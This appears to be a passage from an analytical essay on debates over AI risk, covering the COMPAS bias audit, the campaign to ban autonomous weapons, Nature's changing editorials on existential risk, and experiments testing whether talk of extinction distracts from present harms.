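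*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the audit's two-year data contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error also distorts the share of labels that turn out to be right, which is the basis of the company's defence. It has little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The dispute is a fair test of openness, the remedy in *Nature*'s editorial. Openness clearly worked in one way, because Florida's strong records laws let reporters check a commercial product, and the company and an independent researcher could then check the reporters' work. But ProPublica needed the scores and the later outcomes, and a company could publish every source of its data without revealing either. Openness also doesn't settle which of two definitions of fairness to use. In 2026, anyone who uses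 a score to sort people from groups with different rates of the predicted outcome still has to make that choice, because better predictions reduce the conflict between the definitions but don't remove it.

### Autonomous weapons

Symons reports nothing from *Nature*'s editors on autonomous weapons in 2016, so it is unclear whether they took a side. Many AI researchers had done so by then. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute released a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Asaro reports in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that about 1,500 AI and robotics researchers signed it within a week or so. Hawking and Musk signed it too, so both had also endorsed a warning about a much nearer danger than superintelligence.

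The letter's evidence was a forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* dismissively compared the 437-word text to a Facebook post.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons feared an arms race above all. Asaro, who belonged to a coalition of 54 campaign groups, argued that time was running out to prevent one. Stuart Russell worried that weapons that need no operator let a few people launch a great many at once. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* cites Russell's suggestion that one person with a swarm of tiny armed robots could kill many thousands. Campaigners also thought such weapons threatened the protection that the laws of war give civilians.

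In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, Atkinson argued against a ban. He said robots would replace soldiers who might otherwise die, and an army could perhaps program them to attack only known enemy combatants, which might save civilians too. Gizmodo's writer accepted the first point but doubted that the machines could tell combatants from civilians. In *Debating a Ban On Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of a debate at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lasrick noted that AI researchers were not unanimous either. The American government said that its policy already kept soldiers in control and that early regulation could hold back useful AI research.

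Atkinson's argument about civilians concerns how well a weapon behaves in a single attack by a responsible army. It might be right, but it doesn't address Russell's worry about cheap weapons in the hands of people who want to kill civilians. A ban might not fully address that worry either, because the same drone can fly with or without a human deciding each shot, and inspectors would find it hard to tell the difference from the outside. But a treaty could discourage arms makers from producing such weapons in bulk, and someone planning a massacre would probably have to buy them.

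The letter's forecast was good. Seven years later, Russell (2022) wrote that autonomous weapons "are not science fiction", that fighters were already using them in some conflicts, and that more than a dozen countries were developing highly capable versions.

Diplomacy moved much more slowly. By the summer of 2015, countries had held two expert meetings on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention that restricts especially harmful weapons, such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Opposition from the United States, Russia and a few others then kept the talks from moving on to drafting a ban. In spring 2022, Russell counted 30 countries that supported a treaty, along with the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross. That count is too old to show how many governments support a treaty in 2026, or how widely armies now use the weapons.

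## The 2023 editorial and the dispute over distraction

By 2023 more of the warnings about superintelligence were coming from people who built AI. ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022. In March 2023 many leading AI scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A one-sentence statement in May ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan write in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 AI professors signed it, as well as company executives. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

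### From "cannot be discounted" to "fearmongering"

In the harshest lines, which Price quotes, the editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and contrasted them with serious discussion of "actual risks". They likened the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought the image of an all-powerful machine suited technology companies, because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

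*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) attributes two further complaints to the editorial. The editors argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which makes a catastrophic war with AI-powered weapons more likely. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation. The complaint about war is itself a warning of catastrophe, so the editors can't have objected to discussing very large dangers as such.

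Nature's editors put present harms first in both 2016 and 2023, but they changed how they treated the extreme scenario and the people who worried about it. In 2016 they wrote that machines escaping human control "cannot be discounted", and called the concerns of Musk and Hawking legitimate. In 2023 they contrasted existential risks with "actual" ones and compared people who raised existential risks to conjurers.

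The two positions are logically compatible, because dwelling on a danger can be a mistake even if the danger can't be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee held both views. The committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate problems, but added that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out". *Nature*'s editors could have written the same in 2023, but none of the lines that Price quotes includes such a concession.

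The journal had also moved closer to the position of the think tank it criticized in 2016. ITIF had complained that alarm about superintelligence does harm whether or not the danger is real, and the 2023 editorial made a similar complaint. But Atkinson expected frightened people to withdraw money from AI, while *Nature*'s editors thought that fear was bringing money in.

The 2023 editorial may have grown out of the earlier remark that the extreme scenario gets most of the popular attention, but this is an inference. Price does not mention the 2016 editorial, and different people may have written the two editorials. A change in circumstances would explain the shift about as well. In 2016 the best-known warnings came from a physicist and a philosopher, and a lobby group was mocking them. By 2023 the heads of AI companies were signing such warnings and governments were listening, which gave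 people who distrusted those companies a new reason for suspicion.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Price and Connelly (2023) published the first detailed criticism within a month. In *Nature and the Machines*, they called the editorial "inappropriate and irresponsible" and urged the journal to reconsider. Both had a stake in the subject, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. That October, *Nature* printed their letter "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well". Price then developed the argument alone in the 2024 paper.

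Under Price's rule that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, anyone who dismisses the risk of extinction needs a much stronger case than someone who takes it seriously, because a wrong dismissal would be vastly worse than a false alarm. Price borrows the reasoning from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is so much worse. Criminal courts do the reverse and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price argues only that *Nature* "cannot possibly have had the expertise" to dismiss the danger, not that the danger is real.

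The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 because cold had damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The company's managers overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

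Price wants a much stricter standard for AI because an existential catastrophe could kill eight billion people, whereas *Challenger* carried seven. If NASA's target was right for seven lives, and the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion is about one in a hundred trillion. That is far stricter than even the aviation figure of one serious accident in 10 million flights, and nobody could show that any new technology meets it.

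This is Pascal's mugging again, and Price's answer depends on experts' estimates being far from tiny. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was 5 per cent for an outcome such as human extinction from human-level AI, 500,000 times the aviation figure. The exact threshold hardly matters if such estimates are even roughly right.

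The two cases may not be comparable. Boisjoly knew the seals and had data on how they behaved in the cold, whereas AI researchers are guessing about machines that don't exist yet. Price concedes the difference but considers it one of degree, since NASA had no large statistical trials either. He argues that people who must decide have to use the rough estimates they can get, and that doing nothing is also a decision. This is a good reply to the charge of "fearmongering". It is less useful for deciding how much money to spend on a risk, because a threshold only separates the risks that deserve attention from those that don't.

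Price also leaves out the editors' argument about war. If doomsday talk does speed up a military race in AI, that race could also end in catastrophe, and by Price's own rule even a small chance of that deserves attention. The rule would then be a reason to avoid careless talk of doom as well as careless dismissal of it.

### The distraction argument

Price and Connelly also replied that people can worry about two things at once, and found it absurd to suppose otherwise, "as though we had to stop walking to chew gum". They thought the two kinds of risk were connected. If addictive software is worsening a mental health crisis, for instance, a society will cope less well with every other threat. But a funding agency can't spend the same money twice. Price accepts that choices about resources are unavoidable, and recommends a joined-up approach to avoid wasteful specialisation.

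The distraction argument was in print long before 2023. Two months after *Nature*'s first editorial, Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in The New York Times, that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Crawford called this hand-wringing a distraction from the sexism and racism already getting into software. One example, which MediaPost quotes, was Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. That October, almost seven years before its editors adopted the argument, *Nature* published *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a signed comment in which Crawford and Calo argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from "the real risks of deployed systems".

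By 2018 the distraction argument was appearing in passing, as if it were common knowledge. Olhede and Wolfe (2018), in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, wrote that existential fears often dominate public debate and draw attention away from privacy and bias. Their example of an existential fear was autonomous weapons "going haywire", which many campaigners would have called a near-term harm. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that such fears spread because books like Bostrom's tell wonderful stories that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

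The simplest version of the argument is that attention and money for AI's problems are limited, that talk of extinction uses up some of both, and that these would otherwise have gone to near-term harms. The last claim is the hardest to establish. Musk's $10 million for safety research, for example, might otherwise have been spent on rockets, not on near-term harms.

The version in the 2023 editorial depends more on politics. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, together with similar arguments from other critics, as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

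- it increases hype and investment in AI
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI

A second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

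Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

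Their reply is weakest on companies' public messages. They cite OpenAI employees who complained in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop them from alerting regulators to safety risks. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company can silence its staff about present faults while its executives talk publicly about distant dangers, which is roughly what we would expect if the distraction argument were right.

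Against the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum. They cite evidence that online searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations working on it, had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. This shows that near-term work did not collapse, but the distraction argument is about how much that work would have grown otherwise, which the evidence can't show. They also leave Crawford and Calo's original claim untested, since none of the four effects is about what researchers choose to study. They allow that there may be some distraction, but call the argument as a whole "largely unsupported". One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on existential risk since 2015.

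Brauner and Chan, who helped to draft the extinction statement, tried to show that the two kinds of risk have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI reliably do what its designers intend. An American health system wanted software that would give care to the patients who needed it most, but the software used past spending as a measure of need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. Another is pressure to save money with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Independent audits and stronger public oversight would help with both these cases and more powerful systems. Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of risk sometimes require different work, and somebody then still has to choose between them.

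The dispute itself may do harm. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warned that if researchers fight over policymakers' attention as though it were a fixed quantity, policymakers may start to treat them all as interest groups. They thought a bitter public dispute in 2003 had damaged the nanotechnology community in this way. They proposed that the two camps cooperate on particular policies without settling their deeper disagreement.

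That has not ended suspicion of the industry. In October 2026, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that AI companies had set the terms of the extinction debate by cultivating a myth of their own genius. Ball was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It is hard to see such a resignation as promotion for the companies. Ball's answer is that people in the industry now seem to believe the myth themselves. That may be true, but then they are no longer being accused of deliberately distracting the public.

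### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested one part of the distraction argument, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first and third used only Americans, and half the participants in the second were British. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, or to a control group that saw no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in content.

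Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction worked, in the sense that they made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their effects on the ratings of immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
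|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this, and only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not recur in June. The reported figures for June imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as in May. However, the June sample contained no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat of the earlier test.

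In every group of the June study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about newspapers, funding agencies or parliaments. The control group read nothing, so the headlines about extinction did not displace other news, as they would on a real front page. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas an agency that gives more to one programme must give less to another or find new money. A legislator may stay just as worried about biased software and still spend limited committee time on superintelligence. To detect that kind of distraction, researchers would have to follow grants, hearings and bills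 over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings about extinction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments only as evidence against a simple distraction of individuals, and leaves open what they imply for funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further than the data allow when it concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

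### The editorials since 2024

*Nature* has returned to the subject at least three times. *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* appeared on 12 December 2024. In its summary line, the editors noted that companies want to give machines human-level intelligence and recommended that academic and industry scientists oversee the work together. Eighteen months earlier, they had called the all-powerful machine a "spectre" that served the companies' interests. Human-level intelligence is a more modest idea than superintelligence, but the editors now treated a future machine as something to prepare for. They also wanted industry scientists to share in the oversight, though they had complained in 2023 that technologists had too much say.

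Nature published *AI and misinformation are supercharging the risk of nuclear war* in July 2025. The title links a present harm, misinformation, to a possible catastrophe, much as the 2023 editorial had linked the AI race to war. This catastrophe doesn't require a machine that escapes human control.

The January 2026 editorial was called "Let 2026 be the year the world comes together for AI safety". In the title of the 2023 editorial, the editors had told people to stop talking about doomsday. "AI safety" can cover a biased risk score, an autonomous weapon and a superintelligence, so readers cannot tell from the 2026 title alone whether the editors had changed their minds.
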